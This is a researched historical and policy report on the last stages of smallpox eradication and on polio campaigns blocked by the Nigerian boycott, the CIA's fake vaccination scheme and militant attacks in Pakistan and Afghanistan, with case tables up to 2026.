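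Ethiopia had every kind of haven at once. The government was unwilling at first and always short of resources, and civil war made some areas dangerous. In the northern and central highlands, many people refused vaccination because they preferred variolation, an older practice in which a healer or the head of a family infected healthy people with material from a patient's sores. This usually caused a milder illness, but people infected this way could pass on ordinary smallpox. Yet in the south and east, some villages wanted vaccine so badly that they reported false outbreaks to get a team to come. The local disease was variola minor, a mild form of smallpox, so officials and villagers had little reason to treat it as urgent.

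By 1973 the teams had made good progress, but a famine had begun in the highlands. In 1974 soldiers overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie. The US Peace Corps, which had supplied many of the volunteers, withdrew, but WHO stayed, according to Peace Corps Connect's *Another time, another place, another virus*. Armed groups attacked teams and captured some of their members.

The revolution nevertheless helped the campaign, because the new government, though hostile to the United States, supported it much more than the emperor's had. After Asia recorded its last case, in Bangladesh in October 1975, money and experienced staff also became available for Ethiopia. The last known Ethiopian patient fell ill in August 1976 after variolation.

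### Somalia: a government that hid its cases

Many people thought this was the end of smallpox. In October 1976 the New Zealand newspaper Press reported that health workers were looking for the source of what might be the world's last outbreak, five cases among nomads in Ethiopia and Somalia (*Lost smallpox?*, 1976).

An outbreak had begun in Mogadishu, the Somali capital, in August, the same month as Ethiopia's last case, and continued until January. The Somali government acknowledged only a few of the many cases and concealed others from WHO. It had claimed for years that the country was free of smallpox and had often criticised Ethiopia's campaign across the border, sometimes with good reason, so admitting to an epidemic would have been humiliating. It had also relied on mass vaccination, which left too many people unprotected because the population was largely nomadic and some people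 refused the vaccine.

Concealment did more damage here than turning away a few vaccinators would have, because a containment team cannot surround an outbreak it doesn't know about. Smallpox spread from Mogadishu to the south of the country. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia were the only countries to detect any smallpox after the Bangladesh case, and eastern Africa reported 3,234 cases in 1977 up to early December, according to CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978). Almost all were in Somalia.

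The Somali government changed course in 1977. It accepted emergency help from WHO, switched to surveillance and containment, and offered rewards to people who reported cases. In July, during this effort, the Somali army invaded the Ogaden, a mainly Somali desert region of Ethiopia. Nomads crossed this border freely, and CDC treated Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Djibouti as a single epidemiological unit, so each country needed to know about outbreaks in the others.

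Ethiopian and Somali health officials kept talking to one another during the war. In late September, while Somali forces occupied the Ogaden, both countries sent delegations to a WHO meeting on smallpox in Nairobi, where they exchanged information. The war affected the campaign less than one might expect because most of the Somali outbreaks were in the far south, between the Juba and Shabelle rivers, well away from the main fighting. If the last cases had been among nomads at the front, a meeting in Nairobi would not have got a team to them. Elsewhere, the campaign negotiated passage through war zones, as polio campaigns later did.

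The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the port of Merca, who developed the rash on 26 October 1977. He had caught the virus during a short ride in a vehicle with two patients from a known outbreak nearby. Health workers traced all 211 of his contacts, revaccinated them and kept them under observation, and none fell ill. Searches continued for two more years before an international commission certified that smallpox was gone, and the Assembly accepted its conclusion in 1980.

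### Did diplomacy or biology decide it?

Henderson (1987), in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme*, wrote that success had required "a unique, fully collaborative international effort". Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, also put diplomacy near the centre of their account and stress the hard bargaining behind the programme's early years. Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox*, treats the campaign as an exercise of American power. That partly explains the campaign, but not why the Americans lost the 1966 budget vote or why an American president's support could not win the cooperation of Ethiopia's health ministry.

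Biology may explain why smallpox could be eradicated. The virus had no animal host, and infected people showed symptoms before they could infect others. Villagers could easily recognise the rash from a picture, and survivors' scars helped searchers tell whether a village had had smallpox years earlier. One dose of a cheap vaccine protected most people for years. Polio lacks several of these advantages, partly because many infections cause no symptoms.

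Smallpox disappeared from Yemen despite a poor vaccination programme. Civil war delayed the campaign until October 1969, and it reached less than half the population. The first WHO adviser rarely left the capital and once reported that he had examined his own staff and found no "carriers", a condition that does not exist in smallpox. But the last known cases had occurred just before the campaign began. A huge epidemic between 1957 and 1963, together with variolation, had apparently left too few susceptible people for the virus to keep spreading. In Democratic Yemen, a landmine killed four vaccinators in 1971 and the teams stayed close to the capital for two years, but smallpox did not return. Campaigns could not count on such luck, since the disease persisted among scattered villages in Ethiopia.

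Many countries also eliminated smallpox without much help. It was endemic in 59 countries or territories in 1959 and in 31 by early 1967, before the intensified programme had any effect. If that rate had continued, the rest would have cleared it by about the end of 1975, nearly two years earlier than they did. This comparison overstates the early progress, because the countries that finished first were often easier, and Peru and several African countries were soon reinfected by their neighbours. But it suggests that the superpower agreement sped up a decline that was already under way.

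The malaria campaign is the best evidence against giving diplomacy most of the credit for eradicating smallpox. It had the same organisation behind it, much more money and stronger American support, but it failed because good diplomacy could not make up for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide.

The argument for diplomacy's importance is that biological conditions had long favoured eradication. Jenner introduced his vaccine in 1796, and heat-stable vaccine was available in quantity by the late 1950s, but smallpox was still killing two million people in 1967. The main change after that was in organisation. Countries began to report their cases, a central office moved staff and vaccine to where they were needed, and officials repeatedly asked Ethiopia for permission to visit.

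Biology seems to have mattered more to whether smallpox could be eradicated, and diplomacy more to when it was. But biology also determined how much diplomacy the campaign needed. Small teams could carry out containment on short visits, so governments had less to agree to. Eradicating a disease that required years of access to every household would have taken a much stronger agreement, and nothing in the record suggests that the superpowers would have reached one.

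### The weapons programme and the remaining stocks

The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign. The work continued after the country joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later described production on a scale of tonnes. He also said the military had chosen a particularly virulent strain that Soviet personnel brought back from India in 1967. His account is the main source for many of these details, and outsiders have not been able to check all of them.

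In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill and three died. The government contained the outbreak but did not report it to WHO, and the outside world learned the details only some thirty years later. A former Soviet general attributed it to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, although other specialists have disputed this. If he was right, the country that had proposed eradication had also caused the outbreak it hid. Somalia also hid an outbreak a few years after the one in Aralsk.

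No evidence about 1958 suggests that eradication was a trick, though Alibek's account may raise that suspicion because smallpox is a better weapon once nobody is vaccinating against it. The imported cases were real, and stopping vaccination would leave Soviet citizens vulnerable too. A simpler explanation is that health officials and weapons scientists worked for different parts of the same state and neither had to give way to the other.

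This makes the campaign a weaker precedent for cooperation between rivals than it first appears. The Soviet Union helped to remove a virus that was of no use to it in the wild, at home or abroad, but nobody asked it to give up its useful laboratory stocks. In terms of the eradication game, agreement was easy because it covered only the part of the problem where the two powers' interests matched. If it had required inspections of Soviet military laboratories, Moscow would have had far more to lose by joining, and there might have been no campaign.

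Eradication ended transmission between people but did not destroy the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox, and investigators traced her infection to a laboratory in her building. Over the next few years other countries destroyed their samples or sent them to CDC in Atlanta or a research institute in Moscow, the two laboratories that had analysed specimens for the campaign. Russia moved its collection to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994. WHO inspects both sites, but it can inspect only stocks that governments declare.

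The Assembly has set several dates for destroying the two collections and has postponed the decision each time. Supporters of keeping them say scientists need live virus to test new drugs and vaccines, in case somebody has an undeclared stock. Opponents say the collections are the most likely source of a new outbreak. Routine vaccination has ended everywhere, but the United States bought enough emergency vaccine for its whole population after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Destroying both collections would be less final now than in 1980. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company.

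## Keeping consent: the Nigerian vaccine boycott and its exportations

Smallpox teams needed the consent of the people around each case, but a polio campaign needs the consent of almost every parent, several times, because most infections show no symptoms and the oral vaccine takes a few doses to protect a child. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership of WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF, Rotary International, CDC and national governments, therefore sends vaccinators from door to door. By 2003 it had reduced the number of countries with endemic polio from 125 to six. Nigeria was one of the six, and that year several of its northern states stopped the campaigns.

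### From rumour to boycott

On 21 July 2003 an emir, one of the north's traditional Muslim rulers, told a meeting of Islamic organisations that his people feared the vaccine was meant to depopulate Muslim countries. Some senior emirs dismissed this, but Datti Ahmed, a Kano doctor who headed the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, told journalists that his council suspected the vaccine contained HIV and anti-fertility substances. *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009) dates the formal suspension from the 21 July meeting.

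Kano state announced its suspension in August. Its governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, said sacrificing even ten children to polio was a lesser evil than risking infertility in huge numbers of girls. Sources disagree about whether three, four or five states joined the boycott, but by March 2004 only Kano was still refusing. It held no campaign between April 2003 and July 2004.

Kano's parents had a reason to fear foreign medicine. During a meningitis epidemic there in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, allegedly without a licence, ethical approval or informed consent. Several children died. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that a panel of Nigerian medical experts called the trial a "clear case of exploitation of the ignorant". A court case against Pfizer began in April 2003, and Ahmed referred to the trial when he called for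 the suspension.

Many northerners also distrusted the federal government, which ran the vaccination campaigns. President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south, had just won re-election against a northern Muslim, Muhammadu Buhari. All the boycotting states applied Sharia law, which Obasanjo's government had declared unconstitutional in 2002. Shekarau had won office with help from Buhari and Ahmed's council, so he gained politically from defying the president. The American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq made a Western plot against Muslims seem more plausible.

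Parents also complained that vaccinators kept bringing free polio drops while clinics could not treat more common diseases. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* reports that the use of modern health services in northern Nigeria fell from 18% in 1990 to 8% in 2003, while use in the south rose from 50% to 64%. About 70% of parents in Kano thought the polio vaccine prevented every childhood disease, including malaria, and they lost confidence in it when their children still fell ill.

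The Kenyan case suggests that the rumour alone would not have been enough. Catholic bishops there also claimed that the polio vaccine contained oestrogen, but their boycott failed. The study attributes the difference mainly to the background in Nigeria, including the Trovan trial and the low use of health services.

### How Kano came back

The first remedy was to test the vaccine. The federal government set up a technical committee without Ahmed's council, and still left the council out when it added other prominent Muslims. The federal government, religious organisations and Kano then ran separate tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. Haruna Kaita, a pharmacy dean who led the testing in India, announced that he had found traces of oestrogen. The eradication initiative blamed impurities in the water used for the test and said that the amount would be harmless anyway. In March 2004 a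 presidential committee reported that the vaccine was safe, and every northern state except Kano accepted this. The result did not persuade opponents of the vaccine in Kano because they had never accepted the committee.

Muslim governments and scholars had more influence on the religious argument. The Organization of the Islamic Conference had 57 member states. All but five were free of polio, and many had used the same vaccine. David Heymann, WHO's polio envoy, persuaded Malaysia to put polio on the agenda of the organisation's October 2003 summit, which urged members that still had polio to speed up their eradication work. Islamic scholars later issued fatwas supporting vaccination. An official at the initiative told Kaufmann and Feldbaum that the fatwas turned a religious dispute into a political one, which politicians could settle with a deal.

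In early 2004 the UN secretary-general sent Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat whose father was a northern emir, to meet leaders whom Obasanjo found hard to reach. Gambari argued with Ahmed for four hours and asked him and Shekarau to consider that they might be wrong. Neither gave in, but the Sultan of Sokoto, the north's most senior Muslim leader, declared the vaccine safe in March and led vaccination drives himself.

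Gambari's visit also produced the idea of buying vaccine from a Muslim country. By 26 April, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Nigeria*, Kano had agreed with the federal government and the UN to buy it from Indonesia under Kano's supervision. Nigeria had already been using Indonesian vaccine for years. The purchase let the governor resume vaccination without admitting a mistake, because he could say he had obtained a safer product.

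The governor was also under pressure over travel. WHO's representative in Nigeria made sure he knew that people from Kano might have to be vaccinated before flying abroad, including to Mecca for the Hajj. A Saudi requirement would have been hard to present as a Western plot. WHO published its travel recommendations only on 6 August 2004, a week after vaccination resumed, so at most Shekarau was responding to the threat of them.

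Heymann had meanwhile broken with WHO's practice of dealing only with federal governments by speaking to Shekarau directly. He suggested that a panel of paediatricians could recommend restarting vaccination. Shekarau relaunched the campaign on 31 July and later had his own daughter vaccinated in public. The first four-day drive reached 58% of Kano's children, according to VOA's *Polio Vaccinations Resume in Nigerian State* (2004), but eradication needed more than 90%.

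Nobody outside the negotiations knows why the governor changed his mind. Some of Kaufmann and Feldbaum's interviewees suspected a secret deal with the federal government, while others thought news of one would have leaked. The boycott may have stopped being useful to him.

### Where the virus went

Laboratories traced the exportations by sequencing the gene for VP1, a protein in the virus's shell. Between 2002 and 2005, virus of Nigerian origin reached 18 previously polio-free countries, according to CDC's *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation*. Eleven were in western, central or southern Africa, and the other seven lay along a route that began with an importation into Chad in August 2003.

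| Country | Virus arrived from | Outbreak began | Cases by January 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Chad | Mid-2004 | 146 |
| Yemen | Sudan | February 2005 | 478 |
| Indonesia | Saudi Arabia | March 2005 | 299 |
| Somalia | Yemen | July 2005 | 154 |

The virus spread along the same route from Sudan to Eritrea, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. CDC's *Laboratory Surveillance for Wild and Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses, January 2004--June 2005* found the same West African genotype in Yemen, Indonesia and Nigeria's neighbours, which makes an unrelated local source very unlikely. In 2005, countries with imported outbreaks had 1,000 of the world's 1,856 polio cases, more than the countries where polio was endemic. Controlling the outbreaks cost over $500 million.

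### Why Yemen had 478 cases and Eritrea had one

CDC's report on these importations also covers virus from India, which reached Angola, Lebanon and Nepal. The virus did not establish sustained transmission in eight of the 21 importing countries. Median routine coverage with three doses of oral vaccine was 83% in those eight countries and 52% in the other 13. If R₀ is about 6 and coverage is treated as immunity, the formula for R gives about 1.0 at 83% and 2.9 at 52%. The true values would have differed, because three doses do not protect every child and earlier mass campaigns had immunised some children whom routine services missed. Still, the gap is large enough that coverage could help explain why transmission persisted in some countries and not others.

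National averages also hid local gaps. The median share of districts reporting at least 80% coverage was 63% in countries without sustained transmission and 20% in countries with it. Most of the vulnerable countries had run out of money and stopped their large campaigns soon after clearing polio. Yemen, for example, had not held a national campaign since 2002.

Slow responses made the outbreaks bigger. Indonesia's first patient fell ill in March 2005, but the country did not confirm the infection until May. By the time vaccinators began their first response, 99 more people had developed polio. That response covered only three provinces, and the outbreak had grown to 252 cases before national campaigns started in August. Across the 21 countries, the median delay between the first case of paralysis and a large vaccination response was 92 days.

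Frequent campaigns did not guarantee safety either. Somalia had held them every year, with four national rounds between February and July 2005, but fighting made it hard to reach children. Of its 154 cases, 140 were in Mogadishu.

### How much the boycott caused

Northern Nigeria was already exporting polio before the boycott. CDC's *Wild Poliovirus Importations* shows that the virus had reached Burkina Faso in 2002 and spread to Ghana by early 2003. Outbreaks in Kano began in March and May 2003, before the boycott was announced in August. Routine vaccination was so weak that only 6% of infants in the north-west had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, a figure CDC uses as a proxy for polio coverage. Because of a worldwide funding shortfall, Nigeria also held no national polio campaign in 2003.

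Even so, the timing suggests the boycott did a lot of damage. Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 355 in 2003 and 782 in 2004, according to the September 2005 edition of CDC's *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. Kano's cases of type 1, the type that spread abroad, rose from 32 in 2003 to 143 in 2004, while its type 3 cases fell from 57 to 41. After campaigns resumed, CDC found no new direct exportations from Nigeria to polio-free countries in the first eight months of 2005.

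Northern states other than Kano had 68% of Nigeria's cases in 2004, and most of them had either not joined the boycott or quickly left it. Kano may still have contributed to those cases, because its refusal lowered acceptance of the vaccine across the north. But Nigeria had 1,143 cases in 2006, two years after the official boycott ended, so governors' permission wasn't enough to get children vaccinated.

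The boycott therefore seems to have greatly worsened a haven that was already exporting the virus, at a time when many other countries had let their defences weaken. Some exportations would almost certainly have happened without the boycott, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole $500 million to Kano's decision.

### Vaccine-derived virus in 2025 and 2026

Nigeria's wild polio cases fell from 122 in 2012 to six in 2014. A few more appeared later, but in 2020 WHO's African region was certified free of indigenous wild polio. Nigeria still has outbreaks of paralytic polio, now caused by virus derived from the vaccine.

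The oral vaccine contains live but weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut and leaves in the stool, so it can infect other children. The virus soon dies out if nearly everyone nearby is immune, but if vaccinators have missed many children, it can pass among them for months or years, and mutations may restore its ability to paralyse. In 2005, laboratories classified a virus as vaccine-derived if its sequence differed from the original vaccine strain by more than 1%, and as circulating if there was evidence that it had spread between people.

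This process depends on children being missed, so a patchy campaign is risky. The vaccine protects most children who receive it but can start an outbreak among those who don't. Health workers still have to respond with more vaccination. For type 2, which causes most of these outbreaks, they now use a modified oral vaccine that is less likely to revert.

Vaccine-derived polio gives people who refuse the vaccine a truthful argument. During the boycott, the Emir of Dutse asked why Nigerian children should take a vaccine that was no longer good enough for American ones. The United States had switched to an inactivated vaccine, which cannot cause polio but costs more. A campaign that calls every safety concern a rumour will lose credibility when parents hear about vaccine-derived cases.

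Sokoto, in the north-west, recorded at least 20 cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio in 2025, according to Premium Times' *Inside Sokoto's Fight Against Polio Vaccine Hesitancy*. Officials reported the most refusals in and around the state capital, but at least six of the cases came from one ward in Shagari, a district where 28 health workers served more than 200 settlements. Staff shortages may therefore have mattered as much as refusals in Shagari.

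In one week of February 2026, WHO (2026) reported new detections of vaccine-derived poliovirus in six Nigerian states, including Sokoto. allAfrica's *Taraba Moves to Close Immunisation Gaps Against Polio* (2026) reports that another Nigerian state, Taraba, began targeting wards with many unvaccinated children in September. Across Africa, however, polio detections fell to 183 from January to July 2026, 33% fewer than in 2024, although 133 were type 2 vaccine-derived virus, according to Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%*. Ake's *World Polio Day* (2026) reports that funding shortages are forcing countries to concentrate on the highest-risk areas, which leaves children elsewhere unprotected.

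### Signs that a campaign is losing consent

The BBC reported Muslim opposition to the polio vaccine in Nigeria in July 2002, a year before the boycott. UNICEF's director in the country later admitted that his staff had not seen the crisis coming, because they assumed that evidence that the vaccine was safe would settle the matter. Coverage had started to fall before any state suspended its campaign. A run of refusals in one district is therefore worth investigating even if the national figures look good.

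Official coverage figures can hide the problem. In 2003, northern states reported that campaign rounds reached 56% to 100% of children. But when doctors checked the vaccination histories of young children with paralysis not caused by polio, the median share with at least three doses was only 33% in the polio-endemic states, according to the April 2004 edition of CDC's *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. Such a large gap can mean that teams are skipping homes, parents are hiding children or staff are inventing numbers, and only home visits can show which.

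Complaints about other matters are also a warning sign. Parents who ask why nobody treats malaria may be close to refusing polio drops, and local doctors or clerics who feel excluded can give their doubts authority. The campaign should answer these complaints before an election or a court case gives politicians a reason to take them up. It also has to watch for anger at other medical projects, since the Trovan trial and the fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan both fed distrust of the polio vaccine, though neither involved it.

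## Working where vaccinators are attacked: Pakistan and Afghanistan

Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild poliovirus is still endemic. Kano's boycott ended when one governor changed his mind, but vaccinators in these countries depend on several armed groups for safe access. The Pakistani Taliban and other militants have been killing vaccination workers and their police guards for more than a decade. The Afghan Taliban, an allied but separate movement, restricted vaccination as insurgents and have set the rules for it since taking power in August 2021.

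### Why the virus survives there

Only type 1 wild poliovirus is left. GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* lists three main reservoirs: southern Afghanistan, southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (a Pakistani province on the Afghan border) and the Karachi area. Families, traders and refugees constantly cross the border, so either country can reinfect the other.

Both countries vaccinate most of their children several times a year, but campaigns tend to miss the same children every time. Suppose each round reaches 80% of children. If the misses were random, four rounds would leave only about two children in a thousand without a dose. But if the same 20% are out of reach in every round, they stay unprotected however many rounds there are. With an R₀ of 6, R would be 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the virus would keep spreading even if every other child were immune.

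Case counts include only a small fraction of infections. Type 1 poliovirus paralyses roughly one in 200 of the unprotected people it infects, so 40 paralysed children suggest about 8,000 infections.

The two countries also still export the virus. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists nine cases that laboratories traced to Pakistan, one in Malawi in 2021 and eight in Mozambique in 2022. It also lists three positive environmental samples from Germany, the latest from October 2025.

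### The CIA's fake vaccination campaign

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. It recruited Shakil Afridi, a senior government doctor, to run a free hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town. The agency wanted a health worker to get inside the compound and collect DNA from the children, which would show whether they were bin Laden's.

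The campaign used real vaccine but was not a serious attempt to protect anyone. Afridi started in a poorer part of town to make it look genuine. Hepatitis B vaccination normally takes three doses, but he moved on to bin Laden's neighbourhood instead of returning to give the second. A nurse reportedly got into the compound, though there is no public evidence that she obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May, and the journalist Saeed Shah exposed the scheme in the Guardian in July.

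Militants had claimed for years that vaccinators were Western spies, and now they had a true example. In June 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a commander in North Waziristan, banned polio vaccination there until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Another commander imposed a similar ban in part of South Waziristan. The bans cut off roughly a quarter of a million children from vaccination. Health officials had little to bargain with, because neither they nor the Pakistani government controlled the drones.

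Over three days in December 2012, gunmen killed nine vaccination workers in Karachi and the north-west, most of them women. WHO and UNICEF suspended their part in the campaign. The following month, the deans of a dozen American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest the use of vaccination as cover for spying.

In May 2014 Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, replied for the White House. She wrote that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers, and not to exploit genetic material from them. The concession was worthwhile, but it came almost three years after the exposure. The order applied worldwide but bound only the CIA, and a later director could change it because it was an internal policy. Parents in Waziristan also had no way to check that the agency was following it.

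### What the exposure did to vaccination rates

The best estimate of the damage comes from *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann. The paper uses household surveys of children's vaccinations to compare children who were due for vaccines before the July 2011 revelation with those due afterwards.

They also compared districts, because a before-and-after comparison alone would have mixed up the effect of the revelation with the effects of everything else that changed in Pakistan at the time, such as funding or vaccine supply. They expected the news, and the Taliban propaganda that followed it, to have more effect where Islamist parties had more voters. Any extra fall in vaccination in those districts, compared with elsewhere, is an estimate of the effect. This difference-in-differences design relies on the assumption that both kinds of district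 would otherwise have followed the same trend.

They found that vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20%, in relative terms, for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. With one standard deviation more support, a district that would have vaccinated 90% of its children would vaccinate only 72% to 79%, below the 83% needed to stop polio from spreading if its R₀ is 6.

The estimate measures the gap between districts, so it would not capture a fall in trust that was equal everywhere. It also cannot separate the effect of the CIA's scheme from that of the Taliban's use of it, although a health campaign would face both together. Districts with more Islamist voters may also have had more violence after 2011, so some children there may have missed vaccines because teams stayed away rather than because their parents lost trust. The surveys did not cover the tribal areas along the border,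 where the bans were.

Those areas mattered most for polio. Pakistan's cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 93 in 2013 and 306 in 2014. More than half of the 2014 cases were in the tribal areas. The fake campaign probably made many parents elsewhere more suspicious, but the bans seem to have contributed more to polio's spread, because they kept whole communities of children unvaccinated for two years. It is hard to know whether the commanders would have imposed the bans without the CIA's fake campaign, since they wanted the drone strikes to stop and might have found another excuse.

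### The toll

Militants have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards in Pakistan since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan begins last anti-polio vaccination drive of the year* (December 2025).

The attacks continued in 2026. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) lists several from that autumn. On 22 September men on a motorcycle shot dead two policemen guarding a team of women vaccinators in the south-western province of Balochistan. On 3 November gunmen killed two more officers in Mohmand district who were on their way to join a team. Kidnappers took four polio workers in Tank on 2 November and a supervisor in Jamrud two days later.

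Gunmen also killed eight Afghan vaccinators in the north of the country on a single day in February 2022, six months after the Taliban took power.

### What Pakistan has tried

Police escorts are the most visible response. They have let Pakistan continue its national campaigns, each of which aims to reach about 45 million children. But a campaign uses more than 400,000 workers and only thousands of police, so most teams cannot have a guard. The escorts also shift some of the danger from the vaccinators to the police. Both guards died in the Balochistan attack, though the women they were protecting were unhurt. And an armed guard can make vaccinators look like agents of the state, which militants already accuse them of being.

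Hiring women from the neighbourhood helps vaccination teams reach more children. In conservative districts a man from outside the family often cannot enter a home, so a male vaccinator has to rely on what he is told at the door. A woman can go in and find a newborn or a sleeping child. Parents are also more likely to believe someone they know. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, report that female health workers they heard from in Pakistan were trusted and central to their communities. Both took part in a visit by the eradication initiative's oversight board, so they are not outside observers, but the advantage is plausible. Local hiring does not prevent attacks, though, and most of the workers killed in December 2012 were women.

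Where teams could not enter an area, Pakistan put vaccinators on the roads out of it. Staff at transit posts stop buses and cars at checkpoints, stations and border crossings and give drops to the children on board. This helps limit spread beyond the area by protecting some of the children most likely to carry the virus elsewhere. It does very little for a baby who never leaves the village, so it cannot end transmission inside the haven.

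Pakistan's army has opened some areas to vaccinators by force. In June 2014 it began an offensive in North Waziristan, and nearly a million people fled. Vaccinators waited for them on the roads and in the towns where they took refuge, and reached many children they had been unable to vaccinate for two years because of the ban. Pakistan's polio cases then fell from 306 in 2014 to 54 in 2015, 20 in 2016 and eight in 2017.

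The offensive deserves some of the credit for this, but probably not all of it. Over the same period, Pakistan reorganised its polio programme, setting up emergency centres to run it and using more local vaccinators. The people who fled could also have carried the virus with them. Displacing a million people to vaccinate their children would be hard to justify, and the army did not do it for that reason.

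The access did not last. Militants have returned to much of the area, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, from October 2025, reported that vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, about as many as lost access to vaccination in 2012. Bannu, the district that took in many of the displaced families in 2014, had four of Pakistan's first 12 cases in 2026.

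None of the four responses needed the militants' agreement. Elsewhere, campaigns have negotiated pauses in the fighting.

### Afghanistan: campaigns without home visits

As insurgents, the Taliban sometimes allowed vaccination in the areas they held and sometimes banned it. House-to-house campaigns worried them most, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Commanders feared that door-to-door visitors could identify bombing targets for the Americans, which was a reasonable fear after Abbottabad.

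The war ended in August 2021, which removed the fear of air strikes. That November the new government let vaccinators resume home visits after more than three years, starting with campaigns for 3.3 million children in parts of the country that had been inaccessible, as *Update on Polio Eradication* reported at the time. Afghanistan had only two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. Better access probably helped, but cases had already fallen to four in 2021, mostly before home visits resumed, and Pakistan had only one that year. Large outbreaks in 2019 and 2020 had left many children in both countries immune.

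Home visits did not resume everywhere, and parts of the south continued to vaccinate only at mosques and other fixed sites. Then the Taliban stopped home visits across the country. WHO's committee dates the halt from October 2024, while VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) dates it from September. The government gave no public reason. It still wants people vaccinated, and it holds national campaigns and asks religious leaders and parents to support them, but it objects to home visits, the most effective way of delivering the vaccine.

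The replacement is site-to-site vaccination, in which families bring their children to a mosque, clinic or other meeting place. Memish and Ahmed met a father who had travelled for an hour to a hospital in Kandahar to get drops for his four-year-old. Other parents cannot afford to lose a day's earnings to make the trip.

Many mothers in the south cannot go out without a male relative, and few people take a newborn to a mosque. WHO's committee noted in its October 2025 statement that site-to-site campaigns especially miss younger children. These children most need the drops because they have had the fewest chances to get them. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) also cites the shortage of women vaccinators as a problem. In December 2024 the Taliban stopped women from training as nurses and midwives, which will make the shortage worse.

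Vaccinators at a fixed site, such as a mosque, also have little idea which children they have missed, because they see only those who come. A house-to-house team asks how many children live in each home, records the absent ones and returns for them later.

The quality of site-to-site vaccination varies. EMPHNET's *Technical Advisory Group urges strong action to eradicate polio in Afghanistan* reports that the initiative's advisers backed a "Strategic Reset", which would bring sites closer to homes and track missed children. Campaigns in the east improved markedly in early 2025 and transmission there fell, according to Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*. In the south, where teams added transit posts, transmission remained intense. The advisers still call house-to-house vaccination the gold standard.

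### The counts for 2026

| Year | Pakistan, cases | Pakistan, positive environmental samples | Afghanistan, cases | Afghanistan, positive environmental samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | 141 | 21 | 83 |
| 2019 | 147 | 405 | 29 | 60 |
| 2020 | 84 | 455 | 56 | 49 |
| 2021 | 1 | 65 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 20 | 41 | 2 | 22 |
| 2023 | 6 | 127 | 6 | 62 |
| 2024 | 74 | 648 | 25 | 124 |
| 2025 | 31 | 663 | 21 | 94 |
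| 2026 so far | 12 (4 December) | 118 (mid-August) | 42 (25 October) | 58 (mid-August) |

The figures up to 2025 are from WHO's global update. For 2026, the sample counts come from Khaama Press (2026), the Afghan case figures from ABC Color, and the Pakistani case figures from Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

Early in 2026, the virus looked as if it might be close to disappearing. The target was to interrupt transmission in both countries that year. Afghanistan reported no cases in March, although WHO's *Afghanistan Polio Snapshot March 2026* (2026) lists six environmental samples, five of them from the south. By the end of June, the two countries had ten cases between them, compared with 15 in the first half of 2025.

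Those numbers were misleading because polio spreads most in the warmer months, and laboratories take weeks to confirm a case. Afghanistan had seven cases by the end of June and 19 by mid-August. It had 32 by 23 September, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026), and 42 a month later, twice the total for 2025. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42* (2026) described the last figure as needing confirmation, partly because WHO's August update had a different one, but the August figure was older. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) attributes the 42 to the eradication initiative.

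Official warnings were slow to catch up. When WHO extended its travel recommendations in late August, Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) still reported three Afghan cases and one Pakistani case from the committee's assessment. The committee had at least cautioned that falling case numbers did not prove that campaigns were good enough.

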